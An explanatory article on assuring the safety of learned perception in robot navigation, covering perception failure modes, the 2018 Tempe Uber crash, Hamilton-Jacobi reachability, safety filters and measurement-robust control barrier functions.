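# Assuring the Safety of Learned Perception in Robot Navigation

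## What does learned perception do in a navigating robot, and how does it fail?

Learned perception uses a trained neural network to turn data from a camera, a depth sensor or a lidar (a scanner that measures distance with laser light) into estimates of where the robot is, where the obstacles are and what they are. The robot uses these estimates to steer. Delivery robots, drones and self-driving cars rely on learned perception because nobody has managed to write rules that find a chair or a pedestrian in an image under every light and from every angle. A network instead learns the task from examples, so its errors depend on the training data and on millions of fitted numbers. An engineer cannot derive these errors from physics the way she can derive a braking distance from speed and friction.

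Established mathematical methods for proving that a moving machine avoids collisions, such as reachability analysis, assume exact knowledge of the machine's state and the obstacles around it. A robot with learned perception relies instead on a network's estimates, some of which are wrong, so a proof based on them may not hold.

### From image to motion

For example, a wheeled robot might be driving down an office corridor at 1.5 m/s, a brisk walking pace, towards a chair left in its way. It can detect the chair only through a camera and the network that processes the images. The robot starts braking 0.3 s after capturing an image and then slows at 1.5 m/s². It travels 0.45 m before braking starts and another 0.75 m (speed squared, divided by twice the deceleration) before it stops. If the network first detects the chair at less than 1.2 m, braking alone cannot prevent a collision.

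In each cycle, the robot's camera delivers an image, and the network draws boxes around the objects in it and estimates their positions in the room. A mapping step merges these boxes with those from earlier images and divides the floor into free, occupied and unknown space. The planner searches for a path to the goal through the free space, and the controller converts that path into wheel speeds. The robot moves, and the next image comes from a slightly different place. In *Perceive With Confidence*, Dixit, Mei and colleagues (2024) study a four-legged robot that has essentially this structure and moves among chairs. They stress that the planner's choices determine where the camera will view the obstacles from next, so any change to the perception or the planner also changes the images the network receives.

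The robot's state is the set of physical quantities that describe it at one moment, such as position, heading and speed. Its dynamics are the equations that give the next state from the present one, the command and any disturbance, such as a slippery patch of floor. The sensor map is the function from the robot's state and surroundings to the raw image. Dixit and colleagues write it as o = σ(s, E), where s is the state, E is the environment and o is the observation. Engineers have formulas for the dynamics but no usable formula for a camera's sensor map, because the picture of a chair depends on its fabric, the lamp overhead and the glare from the window. The network has to work backwards from the image without knowing this function, and the perception error is the difference between its output and the truth. The size of that error depends on the operating domain, which is the stated set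 of conditions (places, lighting, speeds, obstacle types) for which the makers intend the robot.

Learning can handle one step of the cycle or all of it. *Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (Chakraborty, Gupta and Bansal, 2024) uses an example of the first kind, TaxiNet, in which a simulated light aircraft taxis along a runway. A network takes the image from a camera on the wing and estimates the aircraft's distance from the centreline and its heading error. A one-line formula then converts these estimates into a rate of turn. An end-to-end policy instead uses a single network to go from image to command. It has no intermediate output that can be compared with a physical measurement, so perception error is hard to define and only the resulting motion can be judged.

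### Kinds of failure

The simplest failure is a missed obstacle, such as a chair standing where the map shows free floor. Misdetection is somewhat broader and includes any occupied space reported as free. Dixit and colleagues count a misdetection whenever the predicted boxes don't completely cover the real objects, so a box that leaves out two chair legs qualifies. This strict definition is reasonable for a robot that plans to pass close to objects.

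The reverse error is a false obstacle, or "ghost", detected where nothing stands. In a corridor a ghost mostly delays the robot, but on a road it can make a car brake hard in front of other traffic. Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026), in *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, found a ghost in recorded driving data that persisted for 19 s, some 20 to 25 m ahead of a car travelling at about 8 m/s. Responding to it required no more than 1.6 m/s² of braking in any single frame, but over the whole episode the unwarranted braking added up to 7.2 m/s of lost speed. Ghosts also do indirect harm, because engineers who fear them design systems to brake less readily.

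When a network misjudges distance, the direction of the error matters more than its size. *Rethink 3D Object Detection from Physical World* (2025) proposes scoring detectors by their effect on planning. Under its scoring, a distance error is unsafe only if the object appears farther away than it is and the error exceeds the planner's margin, which is 0.5 m in the paper. Suppose the corridor robot brakes at the last moment and its network places the chair half a metre too far away. The robot then starts braking 0.5 m late and hits the chair at about 1.2 m/s. If the network had placed the chair half a metre too near, the robot would have stopped early and briefly blocked the corridor.

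Labelling an object wrongly, such as calling a chair a bin, makes no difference to a planner that steers around all objects in the same way, but it matters when the software uses the label to predict how the object will move, as the software in the Tempe accident did.

The last failure is a wrong estimate of the robot's own position. A robot that estimates its location by adding up small movements also accumulates their errors, so the estimate drifts until the robot turns half a metre before it reaches a doorway. Designers counter drift by repeatedly matching the sensor data against a stored map. A single wrong estimate can also do damage. If the TaxiNet network estimates that the aircraft is on the centreline and correctly aligned when it is really 5 m to one side, the formula yields no turn, and the aircraft carries on towards the edge.

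*Fault-Tolerant Perception for Automated Driving A Lightweight Monitoring Approach* (2021) argues that no universal threshold for tolerable speed and position errors can exist, because the same error is safe in one situation and unsafe in another.

### Why average accuracy says little about safety

Developers usually judge a detector on a test set, a collection of images with known answers, and summarise the result in averages such as recall, the share of real objects that the detector finds. Kaul and colleagues point out that a missed parked car 50 m away in the next lane lowers recall exactly as much as a missed car 10 m ahead on a collision course. Scores based on how well the predicted boxes overlap the true ones have a similar weakness, which *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection* (2026) criticises in two of the standard driving benchmarks. *EPSM* (2025), which proposes its own safety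 score, notes that a detector with high averages may still make the misdetections that lead to severe accidents.

Speed is one reason. For a stationary obstacle, the formulas of Kaul and colleagues reduce to a required braking of v² / (2(R − v·t)), where v is the speed, R the distance and t the reaction time, which they also set to 0.3 s. If the corridor robot's network first detects the chair at 2 m, the robot needs about 0.7 m/s², half of its available braking. At 0.8 m it needs 3.2 m/s², more than twice what is available. A robot at rest needs no braking at any distance. Chakraborty and colleagues make the same comparison between a stationary robot and a fast drone. In one of the recorded cases in Kaul and colleagues' paper, a perception system failed to detect a real car in its own lane for about 16 s. The required braking peaked at 2.4 m/s² in the first seconds, then fell to zero as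 both cars came to a stop, while the system was still missing the car.

Across two large sets of recorded drives, 65% to 93% of the errors fell below the criticality thresholds that Kaul and colleagues had chosen. The share depends on those thresholds, and a planner cannot react to errors in a recording, so they offer their measures for screening failures, not as a substitute for driving tests. Still, the range leaves little doubt that most errors in a raw count hardly matter and that the count obscures the few dangerous ones.

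The other reason is that errors cluster in time. Successive images of a chair are nearly identical, so a network that misses the chair in one will probably miss it in the next. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) analyzes a case in which a car approaches a stopped vehicle. The tracker, which carries objects over from frame to frame, drops the vehicle after 9 consecutive misses, and 5 more lead to a crash. If the detector missed one frame in ten at random, the probability of 14 misses in a row starting at any given frame would be one in a hundred trillion. If each miss instead had a 90% chance of being followed by another, a quarter of all runs of misses would last 14 frames or longer, even with the same average miss rate and therefore the same 90% recall on the test set.

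*Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) simulated a car with artificially degraded perception following another car. More frequent detection reduced collisions only up to a frequency of about 75%, while the length of the gaps between detections had a much stronger effect throughout. The 75% figure applies only to that scenario, but the underlying mismatch is general. *The missing link* (2021) explains that the network handles single frames, while hazards arise from sequences of errors. For example, repeated small errors in position can add up to a wrong speed for an oncoming car, causing the software to turn left in front of it.

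How dangerous even a sequence of errors is depends on the planner that receives it. *The Decision Value of Perception Compute* (2026) compared lower-compute and higher-compute perception for two published driving planners. For one planner, the higher-compute mode worsened the safety score in 44% of the situations where it changed the score. For the other, the score changed in only 5 of 1,440 situations. Such changes were rare, so the percentages are rough, but a better detector evidently does not always make a car safer.

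### The Tempe accident

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo XC90 test vehicle controlled by experimental driving software from Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last seconds before the crash from the vehicle's data in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

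| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Label given to the pedestrian | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | vehicle (radar) | none |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | other (lidar, as in all later rows) | stationary |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | vehicle | stationary |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | vehicle | along the lane to the left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | vehicle and other, alternating | along the left lane and stationary, alternating |
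| 2.6 | 44.6 | bicycle | stationary |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | bicycle | along the left lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | other | stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | bicycle | fully in the car's lane |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | bicycle | fully in the car's lane |

The sensors detected the woman 5.6 s before the impact, and the software tracked her to the end but never labelled her a pedestrian. Each time the label changed, the software discarded the object's earlier positions and so had no movement to extrapolate. It treated her steady walk across the road as a series of different objects, most of them new and stationary. When a label lasted long enough to build up some history, the software predicted that a vehicle or bicycle would follow its lane. It assigned no goal to objects labelled "other". The designers had not provided for people who cross away from a crosswalk, although the company trained its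 human operators for that situation.

Because of the delay, the car had to brake much harder to stop in time. At 3.9 s before impact, it was about 74 m from the point of impact and could have stopped with a deceleration of about 2.7 m/s², which is ordinary firm braking. When the software first placed the pedestrian in the car's path, 1.2 s before impact, about 22 m remained. Stopping in that distance would have required more than 8 m/s², which exceeded the software's limit of 7 m/s².

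Because Uber was concerned about false detections, the software suppressed braking for one second whenever avoiding a collision required braking beyond the limit. This delay was meant to give the software time to check whether the hazard was real and the operator time to take over, but the software did not signal to her that it was suppressing braking. After that second, full braking could no longer prevent the crash, and the design did not allow full braking just to make a crash less severe. At 0.2 s before impact, the software sounded an alert and planned a gentle slowdown.

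Avoiding the collision therefore depended on the operator. She was streaming a television show on her phone and had spent 34% of the time in motion looking down. She looked down again 6 s before the impact, looked up about 1 s before it, and touched the steering wheel 0.02 s before it. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had 2 to 4 s to respond. It named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, and Uber's poor risk assessment and weak oversight of its operators as contributing factors. It also noted that people get worse at supervising automation as its failures become rarer. About five months before the crash, Uber had cut the number of operators per car from two to one. It had also disabled Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking during automated driving. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed ideal sensors, that system avoided the collision in 17 of 20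 variants and cut the impact speed to under 10 mph in the other three.

Uber's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times before the crash, and the software logged no sensor or system failure that night. Uber later changed the software to keep an object's history when its label changed, and removed the one-second suppression. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, Uber then replayed the sensor data through the new version, which classified the pedestrian correctly 4.5 s before the original time of impact and began to brake more than 4 s before it. This was Uber's own simulation of a case it already knew, so it does not show how the new version would handle an unfamiliar one.

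### Guarantee and assurance

A guarantee is a statement proved from stated assumptions. For the corridor robot, suppose the network never places the chair more than 0.2 m beyond its true distance, the reaction takes at most 0.3 s, and the brakes deliver at least 1.5 m/s². Simple arithmetic then proves that a robot that starts its stop at an indicated distance of 1.5 m comes to rest with at least 0.1 m to spare. Assurance is justified confidence, drawn from all the evidence together, that the real robot is safe enough in its operating domain. It requires examining the proof's assumptions, including where the 0.2 m figure came from, whether it also holds for a glass table, and how the brakes perform on a freshly mopped floor. Engineers set out the answers in a safety case, which is a structured argument backed by evidence.

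The literature does not consistently distinguish "assurance" from "guarantee". Dixit and colleagues call their main result a statistical safety assurance, but it is a guarantee because it is a theorem that assumes stationary obstacles and new rooms that statistically resemble the sampled ones. This difference matters in practice. According to the NTSB, Uber's emergency logic did what its designers had specified in the last 1.2 s before the crash. A proof that the software obeyed its braking specification would therefore have been correct but would not have protected anyone.

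## Why does reachability analysis not cover learned perception?

Reachability analysis uses a system's equations of motion to work out which states the system can reach and which it can avoid. For collision avoidance, engineers mostly use Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, named after the differential equation it is based on. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (Wang, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) describes Hamilton-Jacobi reachability and control barrier functions as the two most widely used families of methods for certifying that a controlled machine stays safe. Both can protect a robot from a bad planner, even one that nobody understands, but not from an incorrect estimate of its surroundings, because they take that estimate as an input.

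### The game between control and disturbance

The analysis begins with the dynamics, ẋ = f(x, u, d), where x is the state, u the command and d the disturbance. The engineer doesn't know d in advance and assumes only that it stays within a bounded set, for example that a wet floor never reduces the robot's braking by more than 0.3 m/s². She also defines the failure set, usually with a function l(x) that gives the distance to the nearest obstacle and is negative inside it.

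Distance alone is a poor guide to safety, because a robot half a metre from a chair can no longer stop in time at 1.5 m/s. The analysis therefore looks at the whole future of each state and treats it as a game between two players. One chooses commands to maximise the smallest distance that ever occurs, and the other chooses disturbances to minimise it. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (Derajić, 2026) lets the disturbance player react to the current command but not foresee later ones. This is pessimistic, since disturbances from a real floor don't react to commands, and a state that is safe against a player who can react is also safe against disturbances that don't.

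The outcome of the game under best play is the value function:

V(x) = min over disturbances, max over commands, of the smallest l along the resulting path

If V(x) is negative, the disturbance can force a collision from state x whatever the robot does. All such states form the backward reachable tube. From any state outside the tube, the robot can always avoid the failure set. The result holds for a chosen time span, which engineers usually extend until V stops changing.

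A computer finds V on a grid of states. It starts with V equal to l everywhere and works backwards in small time steps. At each grid point it finds the best command against the worst disturbance, then stores the smaller of l and the value of the state they lead to. The set of unsafe states grows outwards from the obstacle, first to states where the robot is close and moving fast, then to states from which every command leads to those. The amount of computation grows steeply with the number of state variables. A grid with 31 points per variable has about 0.9 million points for four variables, 29 million for five and 890 million for six. Derajić puts the practical limit at roughly five or six variables.

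For the corridor robot, the distance p to the chair and the speed v are the only variables needed. If the robot can brake at 1.5 m/s² and has no room to swerve, full braking stops it at a distance V = p − 0.3v − v²/3 from the chair. The last two terms are the distances it covers while reacting and while braking. The edge of the tube is where V = 0, which is 1.2 m from the chair at 1.5 m/s and 0.41 m at half that speed. If a wet floor can reduce the braking by up to 0.3 m/s², the worst case is a full reduction throughout the stop, which moves the edge at 1.5 m/s out to 1.39 m.

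### Safety filters and barrier functions

A switching rule puts the tube to use on a moving robot. While V(x) is positive, the rule passes the planner's command through unchanged. When the robot reaches the edge of the tube, the rule replaces that command with the one that raises V fastest under the worst disturbance, which in the corridor is full braking. Any planner can be used, because the rule doesn't rely on it.

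This is an example of a safety filter. Wang and colleagues describe such a filter as a monitor that checks each proposed command, a fallback policy that keeps the robot in the safe set, and a scheme for intervening. A robot that starts in the safe set stays there if the filter rejects every command that fails the monitor and the fallback always passes. They also note that switching can make the robot jerk back and forth between the planner's command and the fallback's if the planner keeps driving towards the edge of the safe set.

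Control barrier functions give a smoother correction. A control barrier function h is non-negative on a safe set, and at every state in that set some available command satisfies

ḣ(x, u) ≥ −α(h(x)),

where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. Far from the edge h may fall quickly, and at the edge it may not fall at all. At each cycle, the filter solves a small optimization problem to find the command closest to the planner's that meets this condition.

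If we ignore reaction time, h = p − v²/3 works for the corridor robot. With α(h) equal to h per second, the condition requires braking of at least 1.5·(1 − h/v). At a speed of 1.5 m/s, the filter requires no braking until the chair is 2.25 m away. The required braking is 0.75 m/s² at 1.5 m and the full 1.5 m/s² at 0.75 m.

Finding h is the hard part. According to Wang and colleagues, no universal method exists for finding it, and a valid barrier function often certifies a smaller safe set than the value function does. For perception, though, the choice between the two methods makes little difference, because both need the equations of motion, a bound on the disturbance, the robot's exact state and the true position of the obstacles. The obstacles' position is part of l in reachability analysis and part of h in the barrier function method.

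### Protecting a learned planner in an unknown building

A robot in an unfamiliar building has no complete map from which to derive the failure set. *An Efficient Reachability-Based Framework for Provably Safe Autonomous Navigation in Unknown Environments* (Bajcsy, Bansal and colleagues, 2019) handles this cautiously by treating all space that the sensors have not yet covered as an obstacle.

The robot starts in a small region that is known to be free, which in the running example is everything within 1.5 m. The software computes V with all other space in the failure set, and the planner drives the robot as long as it stays outside the tube. As the sensors reveal more free floor, the software adds it to the map and recomputes V, so the safe set grows. The filter keeps the robot inside the known free space, so it can't run into an obstacle it hasn't yet seen. But the robot drives slowly and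 hesitantly early on, when the software still treats most of the building as solid.

Recomputing V from scratch took 21 to 52 s on average in their simulations, far too long for a moving robot. They cut this to 0.6 to 1.2 s by starting from the previous solution and updating only the grid points affected by newly revealed space. They proved that reusing the old solution can make the safe set too small but never too large. In the simulations, the safe set wrongly excluded only about 0.2% to 0.5% of the states.

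Computing time has since become a smaller problem, at least for simple robot models. Weekly and Bayen (2026), in *Online Hamilton–Jacobi Reachability Onboard the Robot Control Loop*, solve standard pursuit problems on a workstation graphics processor in 9 ms with three state variables and 16 ms with four. That is fast enough to recompute the tube in every control cycle.

Bajcsy and colleagues first tested their filter on a simulated car with two conventional planners. The car reached its goal with both planners, using either a lidar or a camera. The filter intervened more often with the camera, whose narrow view left more of the surroundings unknown. They then tested a learned planner, a neural network that takes a colour image and a goal position and proposes where the robot should go next. In a simulation built from scans of Stanford buildings, the robot had to pass through a narrow hallway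 and then a doorway. The planner alone drove it into the door, which was blocking most of the camera's view. With the filter, the robot turned on the spot to see more of its surroundings and then went through. On a TurtleBot 2, a small wheeled research robot, the planner alone took a corner badly and hit a chair. With the filter, the robot avoided the chair and reached the goal. These are demonstrations in single scenes and give no failure rate.

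In both tests, the network only chose where to go, and the filter got its obstacle data from another source. In the simulation, that source was the scanned geometry of the building. On the real robot, it was a map that the team had made beforehand to avoid the delays and inaccuracies of mapping on the move, and the filter received only the part within the camera's current view. The proof also assumes that the robot's state is always known accurately and that perception is perfect within the sensor's range. The paper leaves erroneous perception, sensor noise and moving obstacles to future work.

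The assumption of perfect perception would be hard to drop from this design, because the map of free space is the union of everything the sensors have ever shown to be free. If a network missed the chair in a single image, the floor under the chair would enter the map as free and stay there, however often the network detected the chair afterwards. An engineer could let later images overrule earlier ones, but then the safe set could shrink while the robot was moving, and the proof requires that it never shrink. According to Derajić, such a design would have to ensure at every update that the robot's current state also lies in the new safe set. The constraints that the filter enforced under the old map do not guarantee this.

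### A correct filter with a wrong distance

Suppose the corridor robot's filter has exact dynamics and an exact value function, and the robot begins to stop when the computed V reaches zero. The only inputs that could be wrong are the chair's distance, which comes from the network, and the robot's own speed.

| Input to the filter | True distance when the stop begins | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| correct | 1.2 m | stops just short of the chair |
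| chair 0.5 m too far away | 0.7 m | hits the chair at about 1.2 m/s |
| speed of 1.2 m/s instead of 1.5 m/s | 0.84 m | hits the chair at about 1.0 m/s |
| chair missing | never begins | hits the chair at 1.5 m/s |

In the second row, the network still estimates that the chair is 0.5 m ahead at the moment of impact. The braking distance at the remaining speed is also 0.5 m, so the computed value is zero. The log of the run would show that the filter never let the robot into the tube.

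In the last row, the software computes V for the next object the network detects, perhaps a wall 10 m further on. The value stays large, so the filter does not act. A barrier function would have the same problem because its h contains the same distance. If the estimated distance to the chair were 0.5 m too long, the barrier function would require braking at only 1.0 m/s² at the point where the robot needs its full 1.5 m/s².

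### Why the analysis cannot absorb the camera

Reachability analysis can handle a neural network, because the network's weights are known numbers, so the network itself is not what prevents the analysis from including both the camera and the network. *Failing with Grace* (Vlantis, Bridgeman and Zavlanos, 2021) applies reachability analysis to a simulated robot with a neural network as its controller. The method divides the state space into cells and passes each cell through the network as a set of intervals, which gives a region guaranteed to contain the robot's next states. Where that region overlaps with unsafe states, the method divides the cell more finely and retrains the network to reduce the overlap. This gives a worst-case bound on how far the robot can stray into unsafe states.

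But their network receives the robot's state directly, and the obstacles are polygons of known shape. With a camera, the intervals would have to pass through the sensor map from the robot's state to the image, and no one can write that function down. Engineers can generate the images with a simulator, as Chakraborty and colleagues did for the taxiing aircraft, but the resulting tube describes the aircraft's motion on the simulated runway, not the real one.

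Adding the surroundings to the state does not help either. The analysis would then need an equation, or at least a bound, for how everything that affects the image changes, including the lighting and any people about to come round the corner. It would also need a fine enough grid over all these variables. In practice the grid is limited to five or six dimensions, and even a 32 by 32 greyscale image consists of 1,024 numbers. An engineer can assume a top speed for a pedestrian the robot is already tracking and let the disturbance player choose the pedestrian's steps, but she can't do the same for things that have not yet come into view. Derajić makes this distinction for maps, noting that a model can describe how known geometry shifts as the robot moves but can't determine what lies beyond the sensor's range or behind an occlusion.

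A more basic difficulty is that the failure set itself comes from perception. Weekly and Bayen argue that a reachability layer is what allows a black-box policy to be trusted in safety-critical use. This is convincing for a policy that chooses commands, because the filter can overrule it, but much less convincing for a network that supplies the filter with obstacle positions. Derajić distinguishes the true failure set from the one that the robot's observations represent, and assumes that the robot is never in a state from which it can no longer avoid the part missing from the observations. For the corridor robot at full speed, this means that the chair must appear in the map before it is 1.2 m away. He calls this a requirement on the sensing and the speed rather than on the safety function, since a controller can't act on information it doesn't have. He discusses range, occlusion and update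 rate, and treats perception as a separate upstream component. But the condition is also violated when the network misses a chair in plain view.

The analysis also needs a bound on the worst error. For the brakes, an engineer can measure the deceleration on the slipperiest floor in the operating domain and add a margin, with some physical understanding of why braking won't be much worse elsewhere. For the network, she can measure how often and by how much it is wrong on a test set, but no physical law keeps the error on the next image below the largest one measured.

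### Treating perception error as a disturbance

Reachability analysis already accounts for unknown disturbances, so perception error could perhaps be treated as another disturbance in the game.

Part of the trouble is that disturbances and perception errors enter the system at different places. A disturbance changes the robot's motion, and the filter then responds to the robot's true state, whereas a perception error instead corrupts the state to which the filter responds. The engineer can correct for this by requiring each command to be safe for every true situation that fits the current reading. If the measured distance is never wrong by more than e, she subtracts e from V, and the corridor robot at full speed begins its stop at an indicated distance of 1.2 m + e.

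How well the repair works depends on the bound e. With e = 0.5 m, the robot starts braking at 1.7 m, which delays it slightly. If the camera can detect chairs up to 5 m away, then no reading permits full speed once e is above 3.8 m, and no reading permits any motion when e = 5 m.

A missed chair is worse than any of these, because the network gives no distance at all instead of a wrong one, and the chair may be anywhere in the space that the map shows as free. If the engineer allows for such a miss and sets no limit on how long it may last, every image is compatible with a chair directly in front of the bumper. The worst-case value is then negative at every speed above zero. The safe set includes only states in which the robot is standing still, which makes it useless for navigation.

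Reachability analysis can't supply the missing bound on perception error. Wang and colleagues describe robust certificates as methods that require safety for every disturbance in a bounded set, and the engineer must specify that set. Barrier functions that allow for measurement error also start from a stated limit on that error. The engineer can choose a convenient limit and complete the proof, but the robot's safety then depends on a number that nobody has justified.

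### The guarantee that remains

Reachability analysis still guarantees that the robot will not collide with anything, whatever its planner does, provided that the robot knows its state exactly, all space shown as free in its map is free and stays free, the dynamics and the disturbance bound are correct, and the robot starts outside the tube. This is a large gain for the builder of a robot with a learned planner, who now has to show that the map is right instead of showing that the planner behaves well in every room.

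The requirement on the map is also one-sided, since the map must not show occupied space as free but may show free space as occupied. A false obstacle that has been in the map from the start makes the safe set smaller but leaves the proof intact. If one suddenly appears in front of a moving robot, however, it can place the robot inside the computed tube, where the proof no longer applies.

### Learned reachability functions

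Since about 2019, researchers have also used learning inside the analysis. Grids can't handle complex robots, and every new view of the obstacles requires a new value function. Derajić therefore trains networks in advance on solved reachability problems. On the robot, the networks compute an approximate V from the current obstacle map in real time. One of his methods replaces the grid with a search over extreme commands and handles systems with up to 13 state variables. Other groups learn what is unsafe directly from camera images.

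A network of this kind is fast, but Derajić warns that a learned safety function "is not automatically a certificate". Near the edge of the tube, a small error can turn a negative value positive and mark an unsafe state as safe. Even where the sign is right, an error in the function's slope can make the filter choose the wrong command. Either error can occur between sampled states, or in rooms unlike those in the training data, even when the average error on the samples is low. Weekly and Bayen likewise describe learned value functions as quick to query but harder to certify. For the largest of his systems, Derajić has no exact solution to compare against, so he tests the learned functions by running the robot model under their control, which gives evidence about the runs he tried.

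A network's structure can guarantee some properties however badly the network has learned. In the corridor, V is the distance to the chair minus the distance needed to stop. Derajić's networks learn only the subtracted term, and their design keeps it from being negative. The computed V therefore can't exceed the distance to the nearest mapped obstacle, so no state inside such an obstacle can count as safe. The network may still underestimate the stopping distance and let the robot come too close at speed. The distance to the nearest obstacle also comes from the map, so the calculation leaves out any chair that perception has missed, however well the network has learned the subtracted term.

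## What can be guaranteed if the perception error is bounded?

A known bound on the perception error restores the safety proof, because the engineer can subtract the bound from the robot's safety margin. Justifying the bound for a trained network is harder, because the network's error depends on the robot's position and the camera's view from there.

### A speed limit from an error bound

In the simplest case, a corridor robot must stay at least 0.5 m from a chair, and its controller sets the speed directly, with no reaction time or braking distance. With an exact distance measurement, the barrier condition with a gain of 1 per second limits the robot's speed in m/s to the distance in metres minus 0.5. The limit reaches zero at 0.5 m, so the robot never gets closer than that.

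If the network estimates the distance as d, with an error of at most e, the chair may be as near as d − e. The permitted speed therefore becomes d − 0.5 − e.

| Error bound e | Permitted speed at d = 2 m | True distance at which the robot finally stops |
|---|---|---|
| 0 m | 1.5 m/s | 0.5 m |
| 0.3 m | 1.2 m/s | 0.5 to 1.1 m |
| 0.75 m | 0.75 m/s | 0.5 to 2.0 m |
| 1.5 m | 0 m/s | 0.5 to 3.5 m |

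The robot stops when its estimated distance to the chair falls to 0.5 m + e. If the network overestimates the distance by e at that moment, the true distance is exactly 0.5 m. If it underestimates the distance by e, the robot stops 2e farther from the chair than necessary. Without the margin, a constant overestimate of 0.6 m would let the robot roll into the chair at 0.1 m/s.

Errors may cluster in time without harming the proof, as long as each of them is below e.

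### Keeping the robot where the bound holds

A network trained on images from one part of a building may fail in another, so a single error bound for all places is usually false or too large to be useful. In *Robust Guarantees for Perception-Based Control*, Dean, Matni and colleagues (2019) use a bound that holds only near the training data and a controller that keeps the robot there. They believed this was the first such guarantee for a vision-based control system.

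They assume known linear dynamics, in which the next state is a weighted sum of the present state, the command and a disturbance. A learned perception map turns the image into an estimate of part of the state, such as position. The central assumption is smoothness. Within a radius r of each training point, the perception error may change by at most S metres for every metre of distance from that point. This requires both the image and the network's output to change gradually as the robot moves. If R is the largest error on the training data and D the robot's distance from that data, the error E satisfies

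E ≤ R + S·D.

The estimate of S is the steepest slope found among many additional images taken around each training point, plus a margin that shrinks as the sampling gets denser.

The robot's distance from the data depends in turn on the error, because a wrong estimate leads to wrong steering. For a linear system, an engineer can calculate how strongly. Let Φ be the largest deviation that a perception error of one metre can cause under a given controller, and N the distance the robot would stray from the training data with perfect perception. Then

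D ≤ N + Φ·E.

Substituting the second inequality into the first gives E ≤ (R + S·N) / (1 − S·Φ), provided that S·Φ is below 1 and D stays within r. (The printed theorem lacks the factor S in the numerator, but the paper's own two inequalities lead to this form.)

Suppose R is 0.05 m, S is 0.2, N is 0.3 m and r is 1 m. A controller with Φ = 2 keeps the error below about 0.18 m and the robot within 0.67 m of the training data. With Φ = 4, the bounds grow to 0.55 m for the error and 2.5 m for the distance. The slope bound only applies within 1 m, so the proof fails. With Φ = 5 there is no bound, because each error could cause a deviation large enough to produce an equally large new error.

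The engineer therefore sets an upper limit on Φ when designing the controller. This reduces tracking accuracy, because a controller that reacts less to its measurements follows its path less closely. Dean, Matni and colleagues show that this condition cannot be relaxed in general, although worst-case conditions of this kind are often stricter than necessary. For a class of systems that includes a simple point mass, they construct a perception error with slope S that destroys stability as soon as Φ reaches 1/S.

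The experiments tested the method on synthetic images of a moving white circle and on dashboard images from the driving simulator CARLA. In both cases the controlled object moved like a point mass, so the CARLA test had realistic images but not realistic car motion. The convolutional network needed about 30,000 training images around one reference path. Over 200 runs, the robust controllers stayed within a bounded distance of the training data. Standard controllers designed without the condition drifted away from the data until perception and control failed together.

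### Barrier functions that allow for measurement error

Most robots have nonlinear dynamics. For these, Dean, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, modify the barrier condition itself. The ordinary condition requires ḣ ≥ −α(h) at the true state. The rate ḣ has two parts, a(x), which is how h changes without any command, and b(x)·u, which is the effect of the command u. The filter knows only the estimate x̂, which may differ from the true state by up to ε, so it enforces

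a(x̂) + b(x̂)·u + α(h(x̂)) − ε·(L_a + L_α + L_b·‖u‖) ≥ 0.

Each constant L is the fastest rate at which one of the three quantities can change with the state.

- The term ε·L_a covers the possibility that the robot is approaching danger faster than the estimate indicates.
- The term ε·L_α allows for the robot being closer to the edge of the safe set than the estimate indicates.
- The term ε·L_b·‖u‖ accounts for commands that do not have the calculated effect. A swerve to the left may bring the robot nearer to a chair whose position it has misjudged, and a harder swerve does so faster, which is why this term grows with the size of the command.

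When ε = 0, the formula is the ordinary barrier condition. For the robot with directly commanded speed, only the second term remains, because that robot doesn't move without a command and its speed has the same effect on the distance everywhere. With L_α = 1, this gives the speed limit d − 0.5 − e.

All three terms matter for the braking robot with h = p − v²/3, because its speed is now part of the estimated state. At speeds up to 1.5 m/s, L_a is 1, L_α is about 1.4 and L_b is about 0.67. Suppose the combined error in distance (in metres) and speed (in m/s) is at most 0.1. At full speed and full braking, the extra terms add up to 0.34, so the robot must brake fully at an estimated distance of 1.09 m instead of 0.75 m. If the estimated distance is any shorter, no command that the brakes can carry out satisfies the condition. So a function that works as an ordinary barrier function may fail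 as a measurement-robust one.

Dean, Taylor and colleagues tested the filter on a simulated Segway, a two-wheeled platform that has to balance. The safe set limited its pitch angle and pitch rate. They first subtracted a constant 0.2 from the measured pitch (presumably in radians, or about 11 degrees). The standard filter let the Segway leave the safe set, but the robust filter kept it inside.

In the second test, a virtual camera with a fixed viewpoint supplied 15 images per second. A kernel regression, which is simpler than a neural network, estimated position and pitch from them after training on 800 labelled images. With the standard filter, the Segway again left the safe set, although its estimates were never wrong by more than 0.183. With the robust filter and an assumed error bound of 0.2, it stayed inside, but its largest error was 0.201, slightly above the bound, so the theorem did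 not strictly cover this run. The constants L were also estimated from a grid of sampled states, so their true values may be higher. The paper shows one run per filter in each test, which is enough to illustrate the mechanism but not to give a failure rate.

A sequel, *Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions* (2021), applied the method to a real Segway outdoors. Only the position came from vision, while wheel encoders and inertial sensors accurately measured speed and pitch.

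### The cost of a large or changing bound

On real robots the perception error varies with the surroundings, and a bound large enough for the worst place makes the robot too cautious everywhere else. *Self-Supervised Online Learning for Safety-Critical Control using Stereo Vision* (2022) found this on a four-legged robot that avoided obstacles with stereo cameras. The standard barrier condition failed to keep the robot safe, and a robust one kept it safe but made it too cautious. Estimating the uncertainty during operation kept the robot safe with less caution.

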